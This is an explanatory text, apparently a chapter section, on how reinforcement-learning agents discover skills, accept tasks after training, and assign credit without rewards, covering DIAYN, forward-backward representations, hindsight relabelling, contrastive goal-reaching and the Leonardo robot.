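Practical systems can't visit every state, so some of them try to learn a varied set of skills. The best-known method is DIAYN, from Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*. At the start of each episode, the program draws a skill number at random, and the agent's policy takes this number as an extra input. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess the number from the states the agent visits. The agent earns a reward when the guess is easy:

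$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

Here z is the skill number, p(z) is the probability of drawing it, and q(z | s) is the probability the discriminator gives it after seeing state s. With four skills, p(z) is 0.25. If the discriminator is 90% sure of the right number, the reward is log(0.9/0.25), or about 1.28. If it can only guess, the reward is 0.

This reward comes from an objective with three terms:

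$$H[Z] - H[Z \mid S] + H[A \mid S, Z]$$

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first two terms together are the mutual information between skills and states, which measures how much you can learn about the agent's current skill from the state it is in. It is high when the agent uses many skills equally often and each leads to distinguishable states. The last term rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible. This pushes the skills apart, because skills that act randomly in nearby states would be hard to distinguish.

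With DIAYN, a simulated two-legged "half cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards and to do flips. On some standard benchmark tasks, at least one skill solved the task although the agent had never received the task reward. But the objective does not favour the skills a person would ask for first. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, but no skill made it walk in a straight line. The objective rewards a curved path as much as a straight one if the discriminator can recognize both equally easily.

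The skills are also unlabeled. One way to choose among them is to try each one and keep the one with the highest task reward. Another is to show the agent a demonstration and use the discriminator to infer which skill probably produced it. The second method worked for standing upright, flipping and falling on the face, but not for a handstand, which no skill reproduced.

On a task where the ant had to walk to a series of points, Eysenbach and colleagues also tried giving the discriminator only the ant's centre of mass, so that skills had to differ in where the ant went. This improved performance because the researchers knew that location would matter. Without such direction, an agent can learn harmful skills. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2023), in *Controlled Diversity with Preference*, give the example of a cooking robot that learns diverse skills with a kitchen knife, some of which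 injure people. They use human comparisons to guide skill learning.

### Which policies the skills leave out

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) proved in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that methods that maximize this mutual information generally can't cover every task, however many skills they learn.

A policy can be described by the share of time it spends in each state, with later time counting for less. With three states, a policy might have the shares (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which are the coordinates of a point. The points for all possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides and corners. If the reward depends only on the state, some policy at a corner is always among the best. Each corner is also best for some reward, so an agent prepared for every task would need a policy for every corner.

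The skills that maximize mutual information lie at corners, so each is the best policy for some reward. But with S states and A actions, there are usually at most S distinct skills, while the shape can have up to A^S corners. For example, with ten states and four actions, there are usually at most ten distinct skills for up to 1,048,576 corners. Adding more skill numbers beyond that limit only produces duplicates.

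The limit arises because the method uses only the policies farthest from the average of all its skills, and these must all be equally far from it. Each new skill adds a condition that the average has to meet. After S skills, the average usually cannot meet another, though exceptions are possible if more corners happen to lie at exactly the same distance. In one three-state example, the method found only two skills.

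More encouragingly, the same paper proves that the average behaviour of the skills is the best starting point for learning an unknown task if an adversary chooses the reward and the agent is penalized for departing from its initial behaviour. The proof assumes an idealized learner that can directly adjust how much time it spends in each state, which Eysenbach and colleagues call somewhat unrealistic. The result supports using discovered skills as preparation for further training, which also worked in the DIAYN experiments, but it does not show that the right skill will already be in the set.

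### Policies that accept a task after training

Newer methods learn a continuous family of policies instead of a fixed set of skills. They also learn how to find the right policy when given a task. Many use forward-backward representations, which separate what an action leads to from what a person wants.

To calculate the value of an action, we multiply the reward for each future state by how often the agent will visit it, counting later visits for less, and add up the results. Only the rewards depend on the task. Suppose the robot is holding a block. Turning left leads to 6 discounted visits to "block in basket" and 1 to "block on windowsill", while turning right leads to 1 and 5. If the reward is 1 for the basket and 0 for the windowsill, turning left is worth 6 and turning right is worth 1. If Ben swaps the rewards, left is worth 1 and right is worth 5, and the robot can calculate this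 without any new experience.

There are two difficulties. A table of visits to every state would be far too large, and the visits depend on how the robot behaves afterwards, which should depend on the task. Forward-backward methods handle both by learning two networks, F and B, along with a family of policies:

$$M(s' \mid s, a, z) \approx F(s, a, z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s, a, z)^\top z$$

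M is the discounted number of visits to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and ρ is how common s′ is in the training data. The list of numbers z represents a task, and the policy for z picks the action with the highest estimated value for that task. During training, the program draws many values of z, so the agent practises for tasks that nobody has requested. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this approach has the advantage of not needing a separate objective for learning useful features.

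After training, a person can specify a task in several ways, as Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) explain in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*:

- **A reward function.** The program takes a sample of states, multiplies each state's reward by B(s), and averages the results to get z.
- **A goal.** If the person supplies a goal state g, z is simply B(g).
- **A demonstration.** The program averages B over the states in the demonstration.

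In theory, this gives the best policy for any reward if z has enough dimensions and the data cover the whole world. With a limited z, the networks have to compress, and some differences between tasks are lost. Tirinzoni and colleagues point out that training then does little to favour one set of policies over another. With poor data, the policies can collapse into a few that are useless for the tasks people care about.

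### How far current systems fall short

In very small worlds, some of these methods come close to perfect. *SUAF* (2026) measures how much each method closes the gap between the policy that collected the data and the best possible policy. On its main group of tasks, the forward-backward method closed 93% of the gap. TD-JEPA, a related method that learns to predict its own future descriptions of the world, closed 99%. An older method based on the layout of the environment closed less than 1%.

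Larger simulated worlds are harder. In *Sparse-TD-JEPA*, Nakshbandi, An and Du (2026) improved TD-JEPA by training it to represent each state with fewer active numbers. They specified each task by giving rewards for a small set of states. On 20 movement tasks, the average return rose from 661 to 714 out of a possible 1,000. On 45 tasks that included mazes, puzzles and moving objects with a robot arm, the success rate rose from 38.0% to 48.4%, but more than half of the attempts still failed. The experiment compared methods that receive the task after training, so it doesn't show how well an agent trained on each task would have done.

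Tirinzoni's group did compare their model, Meta Motivo, with agents trained separately on each task. The model controls a simulated human body, and they tested it on 45 reward functions, 50 target poses and 990 recorded motions that it hadn't trained on.

| How people specified the task | Measure | Meta Motivo | Larger version | Trained on each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Average return | 151.7 | 179.9 | 249.7 |
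| Target pose | Success rate | 48% | 66% | 98% |
| Motion to copy | Success rate | 83% | 84% | 94% |

On the reward tasks, Meta Motivo reached 61% of the performance of agents trained for each reward, and the larger version reached 72%. The smaller model averaged 73.4% across all measures. The comparison is slightly unfair to Meta Motivo on rewards and poses, because the researchers used the best of five training runs for the specialized agents but the average of five for Meta Motivo.

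Returns may also exaggerate the difference. Fifty people who watched videos of the reward tasks judged that the two kinds of agent succeeded about equally often. They found Meta Motivo's movements more natural in 83% of cases and the specialized agent's in 4%. A reward for moving forward doesn't specify what the arms should do, so nothing rewarded the specialized agents for moving them the way a person would.

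Meta Motivo trained on about 29 hours of human motion recordings, which had no rewards or task labels but showed which of the countless possible movements people make. It is therefore not an example of learning from exploration alone. Tirinzoni and colleagues argue that undirected exploration is unlikely to produce useful experience at all with a body as complicated as Meta Motivo's. The model also struggles with tasks unlike those in the recordings, such as moving along the ground.

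Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, applied a similar method to a real humanoid robot, which could copy dances, reach target poses and follow simple reward functions without retraining. They also trained it on human motions and penalized unsafe movements. In simulation, it did 26% worse on reward tasks than an idealized version with perfect information about its body and no random changes to the physics. This is the performance lost by preparing for the real world. They didn't compare the robot with agents trained on each task.

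One of their results shows that even a reward function can leave the intended task partly unspecified. Given a single reward for raising the arms, the robot behaved in several different ways, depending on which sample of states the program used to calculate z. All of these behaviors might satisfy the reward well, but the person who wrote it may have wanted only one of them.

### The price of saying what you want

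Two bits are enough to pick one of four tasks only if the owner and the robot share a numbered list. In practice, the owner doesn't know the robot's internal code for "toys in the basket" and has to convey it some other way. The standard method needs rewards for many states. This is easy if a computer can calculate them, but it can be a lot of work if a person has to look at each picture and score it.

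*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella et al., 2025) reduces the need for labelled data by letting the agent choose what to try. The agent keeps a range of values of z that fit the rewards it has received so far, acts on the most promising one, and uses the resulting reward to narrow the range. In simulated movement tasks, it identified the task within a handful of episodes and eventually matched or beat the standard method, which used far more labelled data. But the main version of the method still needs someone to supply an extrinsic reward after every step, though for less time.

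Prior knowledge can shorten the message further. Suppose 70% of owners want their toys in the basket and 10% want each of the other three arrangements. A robot that always fills the basket will be right 70% of the time without hearing from anyone, and the average information needed to name the task falls from 2 bits to about 1.36. But the robot can't discover the 70% figure by exploring the living room, because it is a fact about owners. Someone has to build it in, or the robot has to learn it from data about people, such as the text used to train a language model.

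Exploration can therefore teach an agent how to do a task, but the choice of task has to come from a person, from prior knowledge, or from a world that people have arranged, such as a video game that reveals new rooms to players who make progress. Prior knowledge works best for people who want what most people want. A robot relying on it would put Ben's toys in the basket every time, until he told it that he wants them on the windowsill.

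## How credit reaches earlier actions when no reward arrives

Suppose Ada shows her robot a photograph of the toys in the basket. The photograph specifies the outcome she wants, but the robot still has to learn which movements produce it. A block lands in the basket only after the robot has gripped it, carried it across the room and let go, and the result alone doesn't show which of these actions mattered. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. The usual solutions start from a reward, but Ada doesn't give one, so the robot's program has to compute a substitute.

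### Passing value backwards

Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton described in 1988, updates the value of a state after every step:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

V(s) is the estimated value of the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it reached, r is the reward it received on the way, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The bracket contains the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one made a step later. The agent can learn before the task ends because it uses the value of the next state as an estimate of all the rewards still to come.

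Suppose that moving a block takes the robot through four states, with the block first on the floor, then in the gripper, then beside the basket, and then above the basket. Opening the gripper in the fourth state drops the block into the basket and ends the attempt. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 1, and let every value start at 0.

With no reward, the error at every state is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so no value changes, however many times the robot drops the block into the basket.

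Now let the program compare each new state with the photograph and add a reward of 1 when they match. In each sweep, it updates all four states using the values from the sweep before:

| Sweep | On the floor | In the gripper | Beside the basket | Above the basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

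Credit moves back one state per sweep. After the fourth sweep the errors are zero again, this time because the values are correct.

The arithmetic is the same if the 1 comes from curiosity. A simple novelty bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited a state. Suppose the block in the basket is the only unfamiliar state in the chain. Reaching it earns 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. If the values have fully adjusted to the bonus at each of these visits, the block on the floor is worth 0.73, then 0.36, then 0.07. The robot has never seen a block on the windowsill, so that state would still earn 1, and the robot starts putting blocks there instead.

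The robot gets credit for whatever is new, and that credit fades as the new thing becomes familiar. The robot therefore loses its incentive to fill the basket at about the time it becomes good at filling it.

### Testing whether a goal holds

The reward for matching a photograph doesn't fade, and nobody has to score anything. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) defines a goal as a test that gives 1 if a state satisfies it and 0 if not. In the paper's robot experiments, the goal was a position for a box or a puck, and the test checked whether the object was close enough to it. A person supplies the goal, and the program computes the number, as the software of the social robot Leonardo did in the 2000s.

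A test of this kind only helps once the agent passes it. Andrychowicz and his colleagues give the example of an agent that has to set a row of switches to a target pattern, flipping one switch at a time. Forty switches have about 1.1 trillion patterns. An agent that starts by acting at random will almost never hit the target, so every attempt gets the same score and the agent can't learn which flips were better. A standard deep learning method solved the problem with up to 13 switches. They argue that rewarding novelty wouldn't help, because the agent already sees plenty of different patterns and there are too many to go through.

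### Turning failures into successes

Their solution, hindsight experience replay, starts from the observation that a failed attempt still achieves something. A hockey player who shoots wide of the net has learned how to hit a net standing a little further to the right. The method works as follows:

1. The agent attempts a goal and stores every step.
2. Afterwards, the program looks at the final state and finds a goal that it does satisfy.
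3. The program stores a second copy of every step with this new goal in place of the old one, and recalculates the rewards.
4. The agent trains its goal-conditioned policy on both copies.

The substitution is valid because a goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions cause. If opening the gripper over the windowsill leaves a block there, it does so whatever the robot's goal was. However, the learning algorithm must be able to learn from actions chosen by a different policy.

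Suppose Ada's robot aims for the basket but drops the block on the windowsill. The original record of the attempt contains only zero rewards. The relabelled copy treats the windowsill as the goal, so it ends with a reward of 1, and value spreads back from that reward to carrying and gripping the block. Ada doesn't want her toys on the windowsill, but the robot can use what it learned about carrying blocks when it aims for the basket again.

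With relabelling, the same standard method solved the switch problem with up to 50 switches. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm on pushing a box, sliding a puck to a spot out of reach, and picking up a box and holding it in the air. Without relabelling, the arm learned none of these tasks. A novelty bonus of the 1/√n form led to some progress on sliding only, while relabelling solved all three almost perfectly. The researchers helped with the third task by starting half the training attempts with the box already in the gripper. They later found that this help was unnecessary if some targets were on the table.

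Relabelling requires knowing what a failed attempt achieved. If goals are positions, the program can read off where the box ended up. If goals are sentences, something has to describe the result in words. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a vision-language model, a neural network that can describe video. They train robots whose policy turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The training method, GRPO, compares a group of attempts at one instruction and makes the better ones more likely. If every attempt fails, none is better than the others and the robot learns nothing, just as in the chain without rewards.

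In one example, the instruction was to put a green container in a bowl, but the robot put tape in the bowl instead. The vision-language model analyzes one failed attempt from the group and either writes an instruction that matches what the robot did or reports that nothing meaningful happened. It then scores every attempt in the group against the new instruction, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for unclear cases.

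On simulated tasks that differed from the robots' earlier training, relabelling matched GRPO's final performance after 6 training steps instead of about 30. On a real robot arm, success rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% without relabelling. In a simulated test, a robot that at first could never close a microwave reached 60% success with relabelling, while GRPO alone stayed at zero. Some of its attempts were relabelled as pulling the microwave door open, which is the opposite of the task but involves the same door.

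These robots also received a reward for completing the original instruction, so the result isn't evidence that robots can learn without any reward. The vision-language model also helped, because it had learned from human descriptions which outcomes are worth naming.

Developers have also applied relabelling to language agents, in which a language model carries out tasks such as operating a computer. *AgentHER* (2026) accepts a substitute goal only if the agent's observations support every factual claim in it and two separate language models judge that the attempt achieved it. In *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025), agents build up a store of written lessons, and relabelling improved their success rates on every benchmark. When the program relabels a failed attempt with a goal it did achieve, the resulting lesson describes what to do rather than what went wrong.

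### Learning which states follow which actions

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that relabelling can be a complete learning method instead of an addition to one. Its agent learns to tell real future states from random ones, as C-TeC does, and never calculates a reward. *C-Learning* (2020) had already used a more complicated form of this idea.

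The encoder φ again represents a state and an action, and ψ a possible later state. The score f is the dot product of the two lists of numbers they produce, which the program gets by multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(f(s,a,s^+)) + \log(1-\sigma(f(s,a,s^-)))\big], \quad f(s,a,s')=\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(s')$$

s⁺ is a state that came later in the same run, s⁻ is a random state, and σ converts a score into a probability. The objective is high when s⁺ gets a high score and s⁻ gets a low one. The program picks s⁺ by looking a random number of steps ahead, and each extra step multiplies the probability of that choice by γ. This builds the usual discount into the training data.

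If training finds the best possible score, it is

$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the program picks g as the later state after action a in state s. The denominator is how often g is a later state overall. Suppose a block is in the basket in 2% of all later states but in 20% of those that follow gripping a block. Gripping then scores log(0.2/0.02) = log 10, or about 2.3. An action that doesn't change the chance of g scores 0, and one that halves it scores about −0.7.

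To reach a goal, the agent picks the action with the highest score. The score's denominator is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice. The numerator equals the action's value under a reward for reaching the goal, so the agent has learned a value function without calculating any rewards.

The data come from attempts at many different goals, so the score estimates how often gripping has led to the basket across all those attempts. This may differ from how often it would if the agent were always aiming for the basket. Eysenbach and colleagues could prove that the method converges only after adding a step that discards some training examples and making further assumptions.

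This is a Monte Carlo method, meaning it learns from what actually happened later in a run instead of from the estimated value of the next state. In the four-state chain, one successful attempt pairs every state directly with the basket, so the program doesn't need four sweeps to pass the credit back.

### One picture of the goal

Contrastive learning can link an action to the basket only if the robot has already put something in it, so an agent that has never reached its goal should have nothing to learn from. Liu and colleagues nevertheless trained such an agent. They gave it a single observation of the finished task, with no rewards, demonstrations or intermediate goals, and told it to pursue that goal in every attempt.

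The experiments used three tasks with a simulated robot arm and one maze. They also included a policy that acted at random, to check that the agent couldn't succeed by luck.

| Task | Successes with random actions | Attempts before the method's first success |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 0 in 600,000 | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 0 in 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Put a peg in a hole | 0 in 600,000 | 15,895 |
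| Cross a spiral maze | 0 in 400,000 | 11,724 |

The first-success figures are averages over five training runs. Long before these successes, the arm had learned to move its hand around, then to nudge and slide the object, and then to pick it up. It also did things with no obvious use, such as punching the lid to flip it over. Once it could reach the goal reliably, it visited fewer new positions.

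Liu and colleagues compared an agent given only the hard goal with one that practised on human-chosen goals ranging from easy to hard. The agent with only the hard goal did considerably better on all four tasks. It also beat a standard method that used a detailed hand-written reward for each task. The agent trained with that method earned more reward as training went on, but rarely if ever completed the task.

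More guidance was therefore not better here. The agent still needed some, because exploration can't reveal which task is intended, and it got that information from a picture of exactly what the researchers wanted. The easier goals only gave it a way to reach the task, apparently not a very good one, and added no information about which task was intended.

Andrychowicz and colleagues had found the opposite in 2017. Their robot arm learned faster when it trained on several goals, even if only one of them mattered. The two experiments used different algorithms and tasks, so the advantage of a single goal may depend on contrastive learning. An agent that combined hindsight relabelling with a more conventional method rarely succeeded when Liu's group gave it a single goal. Their own agent still trained its policy on many goals from its past experience, and it performed worse when they trained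 the policy on the single goal alone.

*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to teams. In battles from the video game StarCraft II, every agent on a team received the same goal, a state in which all opponents were defeated. The comparison methods instead received a reward for reaching that state. The goal-reaching agents were the only ones that succeeded in four settings, and in a fifth they won almost three times as often as the alternatives.

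### Why the agent explores before it succeeds

Liu and colleagues couldn't explain why their agent explored so well. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offer an explanation. The agent does have a reward, although nobody designed one. It is the similarity between the representation of the current state and the representation of the goal:

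$$r(s) = \psi(s)^\top \psi(g)$$

To get this result, they assume that contrastive training makes φ(s, a) equal to the average of ψ over the states that follow. The score the agent maximizes then becomes

$$\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(g) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\psi(s_t)^\top\psi(g)\Big]$$

Apart from the constant in front, this is an ordinary discounted return with similarity to the goal as the reward. The agent can calculate this return for a goal it has never reached, because ψ gives a list of numbers for any state. They prove versions of the assumption for two idealized cases, one where the representations spread evenly in all directions and one where the training runs never share a state.

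At the start of training, all states have nearly the same representation, so every place resembles the goal. Suppose the goal's representation is (0, 0, 1) and the living room rug's starts at (0.1, 0.1, 0.99), which gives a similarity of 0.99. After the robot visits the rug, the sofa and the hallway, training must make their representations differ. The third number doesn't help because it is almost the same for all three. Each representation is a vector of fixed length, so a large third number limits how much the other two can vary. Training therefore shrinks the third number, and the rug might end up at (1, 0, 0), with a similarity of 0. A room the robot hasn't visited stays highly similar to the goal, so the robot goes there next.

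Bastankhah and colleagues prove that similarity falls to zero in this way, but only under strong assumptions. The goal's representation must stay fixed, and the agent's data must not include the goal. All the representations must start with an equal share of the goal's direction plus independent random noise. The proof also assumes representations with many dimensions, large training batches and small updates. These conditions often fail. For example, an agent that reaches a new room halfway through training adds new states after the representations of earlier ones have changed. Similarity still fell along failed paths in their experiments.

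After the first success, similarity to the goal rises along the path that led there, and the agent starts following that path. This is probably because the goal now appears among the real futures of those states, so training pulls their representations toward it. The researchers observed the rise in experiments but have not proved it.

To find out whether neural networks cause this behaviour, the researchers built a version without any. Each state had its own list of 16 numbers in a table, and the program was given the result of each action in advance. They tested it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three places without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the agent solved the puzzle, the states it visited most often became the least similar to the goal, and afterwards they became the most similar. The effect therefore doesn't require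 neural networks, but it does depend on the lists. When the researchers replaced them with a plain table of similarities between pairs of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience and rarely succeeded even then. Two states in such a table share no numbers, so training has no common part to remove.

Another of their experiments may help explain why easier goals did worse. An agent that received a new random goal in each attempt kept returning to places it had already ruled out. The similarity of those places never fell to zero, and the agent often got stuck in small areas where the similarity remained slightly higher. This evidence is only suggestive, because people had chosen Liu's easier goals, while the goals in this experiment were random lists of numbers.

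### States that look like the goal

An agent that pursues similarity to the goal will also pursue things that merely look like the goal. Bastankhah's group showed this by giving a patch of floor in a four-room maze the same representation as the goal. The agent spent much more time in the room with the patch. Even when it reached the real goal, it often detoured to the patch first. In another test, they moved the agent closer to the goal partway through training. It headed for the nearest area with high similarity, although a shorter path led to the goal itself.

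The researchers created the false patch, but agents can make similar mistakes without any interference. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), a four-legged robot first had to walk away from its goal to get around a wall. A 4-layer network gave high values to places a short straight-line distance from the goal, even with the wall in between. A 64-layer network's values followed the actual route.

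Most programs of this kind use networks with 2 to 5 layers. Wang and colleagues tried up to 1,024. Compared with 4 layers, deeper networks improved performance by a factor of 2 to 5 on tasks with a robot arm and by a factor of more than 50 on some tasks with a simulated humanoid. This suggests that many look-alike errors come from networks too small to represent the environment well. A larger network can't help if the two states are identical in everything the agent observes. For example, if the photograph shows only the top layer of toys, a basket of newspaper with three teddy bears on top matches it perfectly.

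Relabelling has a similar problem, because a vision-language model will usually describe some achievement even if the robot only bumped into something. Relabelling helped less when Xu and colleagues removed the model's option to reject an attempt or call it unclear.

### Long tasks

The first state in the four-state chain is worth 0.729. In a chain of 101 states, it would be worth 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, and small errors elsewhere could easily hide it. A discount factor of 0.99 would raise this value to 0.37, but credit would still take about a hundred sweeps to reach the first state. People's reactions add a further delay when they come a few seconds after the action that prompted them.

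Long tasks are also hard to complete in a single attempt, so an agent may have to combine parts of different attempts. Suppose the robot once carried a block from the sofa to the table, and on another day from the table to the basket. Temporal-difference learning can combine the two trips, because the second raises the estimated value of having a block at the table, and updates pass that value back to the earlier steps of the first. In theory, a Monte Carlo method can't do this, since no single run went from the sofa to the basket.

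Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, found that the two kinds of method differ less in practice than the theory suggests. In a large world, two runs rarely pass through exactly the same state, so both kinds must rely on the network treating similar states alike. When they trained agents to carry boxes around a grid, temporal-difference methods were slightly better at combining experience, but network size mattered much more than the choice of method.

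Neither kind of method was reliable with many objects. In one test, agents that had practised moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. They could do this in two familiar moves, but performance fell quickly as the number of boxes grew. One cause was that an agent might carry one box onward while leaving others in the intermediate quarter, an arrangement it had never seen in training. An agent would have many more chances to do this in a living room full of toys.

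Relabelling a long attempt with a new instruction also creates a mismatch, because the robot chose its actions for the old one. A program that learns from the attempt should correct for how likely each action would have been under the new instruction relative to the old. The exact correction multiplies these ratios over all the steps so far. If the ratio were 0.94 at every step, the product would shrink to 0.002 after a hundred steps. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the typical product was about two trillionths, which leaves almost nothing to learn from. They instead used only the current step's ratio, which makes the learning signal usable but slightly wrong.

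### Rewards that keep changing

Temporal-difference learning takes time to pass credit back to earlier states, and an intrinsic reward may change before the credit reaches them. For example, we can run one sweep after each visit to the basket in the chain with the 1/√n bonus. By the fourth visit, the bonus has fallen to 0.5, so the state with the block on the floor should be worth 0.36. Its value is 0.73 because the credit from the first visit, when the bonus was 1, has only just reached it. In a longer chain, early states could hold values based on a bonus that has almost disappeared.

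Similarity to a goal also changes during training, but it gives exploration a direction and, if the agent succeeds, a place to stop. Bastankhah and colleagues compared it with random network distillation, which rewards novelty. The novelty agent also received a reward for reaching the goal. In a plain four-room maze, the goal-similarity agent visited 90% of the available positions and the novelty agent 82%.

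In the next test, the state in one room included an extra number that changed at random at every step, like static on a television. The novelty agent covered 91% of the enlarged set of states, while the goal-similarity agent covered 36%. The novelty agent also spent two to four times as long in the noisy room, even after it had found the goal. When the agents could instead control the extra number but didn't need it, the novelty agent covered 65% of the states and the goal-similarity agent covered 40%. Both agents still reached the goal in most attempts with the noise, so the main drawback of seeking novelty here was wasted exploration.

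The goal-similarity agent has a different weakness when its goal is impossible, as it would be if Ada's photograph showed a basket that she has since thrown away. The version without neural networks explored the whole maze until every state had a similarity of zero, and then wandered at random. Liu and colleagues saw a less useful result with their neural-network agent, which headed toward the impossible goal in a maze and got stuck, leaving many places unexplored. Neither agent had a way to recognize that it should give up or ask for another goal.

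### Goals that a picture can't show

Agents given only a picture of the finished task find different ways to complete it. In one training run on Liu's block-moving task, the arm learned to push the block against the wall of its bin and flick it into the other bin. In another run, it learned to pick the block up and lower it gently. Both methods reached the goal, but the first could break a fragile object.

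Wang's humanoids varied even more in how they pursued the goal. With a 4-layer network, the humanoid fell over or threw itself at the target, and with 16 layers it walked there upright. In a maze, a humanoid with a 256-layer network learned to vault over a wall in its way. Greater ability changed how the humanoids reached the goal, but nothing in the goal favoured the way a person would choose.

The discount can make this worse by favoring speed. The first state is worth 0.73 if the robot moves the block in four steps, but only 0.48 if it takes eight steps to move it carefully, so the robot learns to hurry unless carelessness makes it fail.

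Side effects are also a problem when a goal specifies the task. Nimonkar and colleagues use a function that picks out the part of an observation that counts toward the goal, because people usually care about some property of the outcome and not every detail. If this function covers only the toys, breaking a vase on the way doesn't affect whether the robot reaches the goal. If it covers the whole room, the robot also has to open the curtains to match the photograph. Someone has to decide what belongs in the goal, and they can easily overlook something like the vase.

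In principle, an engineer can turn some rules about behaviour into goals by adding a record of the past to the state. For example, if a flag switches on when the robot enters the study, Ada could make the goal "the toys are in the basket and the flag is off". But she would need a flag for everything she wants the robot to avoid, and would have to think of each one in advance.

*Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) relabels failed attempts at following directions with an instruction that describes the whole path, instead of only the place where the agent ended up. The agent can then learn something from its failures about how to carry out a task, as well as what result to reach. This works less well for teaching an agent what to avoid, because any path leaves out countless actions, and a description of the path doesn't show which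 of them the agent was supposed to leave out.

Bastankhah and colleagues got an agent to stay out of a room by setting the representation of every state in it to the exact opposite of the goal's, which made the room as unattractive as possible. The agent avoided the room both during and after training, and found other ways to the goal. This shows that this kind of agent can respect a restriction while it is still exploring, when a household robot would probably do the most damage. But the researchers had to choose the room and change the representations themselves. Otherwise, the agent would have treated the room as one more place where the goal might be.

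## A curious robot taught by suggestion and pointing

Liu's agent needed a picture of its goal before it started exploring. A household robot would be easier to live with if it explored on its own and took hints from whoever was nearby. Thomaz and Breazeal describe such a robot in *Robot Learning via Socially Guided Exploration*. Their system is the most direct test of what guidance adds to curiosity, because the same program runs with and without a teacher and its environment never supplies a reward.

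The robot, Leonardo, has 65 degrees of freedom, many of them in its face. It can see toys, follow a person's pointing and head direction, and recognize a limited set of spoken phrases. In the experiments it sat in front of toy boxes with buttons, switches and lids.

### Two drives and three behaviours

Most of the curious agents described so far receive novelty as a reward. Leonardo's program instead uses novelty to choose what kind of thing to do next. It tracks two numbers between 0 and 1, called drives.

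The novelty drive rises whenever something changes, for 30 seconds the first time the robot sees a particular change, 15 seconds the second time, and 3 seconds the tenth time. The mastery drive is the robot's average success rate on the tasks it could start from the current state. If there are two such tasks, and the robot has succeeded in three of four attempts at one and one of four at the other, mastery is 0.5.

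These drives trigger three behaviours, and a person can trigger two of them directly.

| Behaviour | What the robot does | When it happens without a person | How a person can trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Turns the latest change into a new task | Novelty rises sharply | "Look Leo, it's open" |
| Mastery | Practises a task it knows | Mastery is low and a known task can start here | No direct way |
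| Explore | Tries an action on an object | Novelty is low or mastery is high | "Leo, try to press the box" |

Often more than one behaviour is possible, and the program picks one at random. Creating a task is more likely than exploring, and exploring is more likely than practising, according to *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006), the doctoral thesis that gives the fullest account of the system.

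### How a change becomes a goal

Suppose Leonardo presses a box and the box switches from off to on. The program compares its descriptions of the box before and after. The feature that changed, "on", becomes the result the goal requires. The features that stayed the same, such as the type of box and its location, identify the goal's object. The new goal is "the push box at location 5 is on". If the robot has no task with this goal, the program creates one with a separate policy.

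The program also computes the reward for that task, which is 1 if an action leads to a state where the goal holds and 0 otherwise. One-step updates then spread value back from the goal to earlier actions, as in the four-state chain. The robot learns about every task from every action, even one it took for another reason, so an attempt to turn on a switch can also improve the policy for opening a lid.

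Novelty leads the robot to create the task but adds nothing to this reward. Opening the box still gives a reward of 1 the hundredth time, whereas a novelty bonus would fade. After each action that fails to reach the goal, the robot has a 10% chance of giving up, so it won't pursue an impossible goal forever.

At first each task is too specific. A robot that has turned on a red button in one place doesn't yet have a task for turning on the same kind of button elsewhere. The program merges two tasks if their goals require the same result and differ in no more than four other features, a limit Thomaz chose by trial and error. The merged goal leaves out the features that differ.

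In Thomaz's example from a simulated playroom, Leonardo learned to open one box by sliding its lid, and later opened a second box by pressing it. The program merged the two goals into a general one, having a box open, but kept both methods because the boxes needed different actions. It can also merge methods when they are the same.

### What a teacher can do

A suggestion only affects what the robot tries next. It makes exploration more likely, but the robot may still practise a task or create one instead. If the robot follows the suggestion, it then looks up at the person, which gives them a chance to comment.

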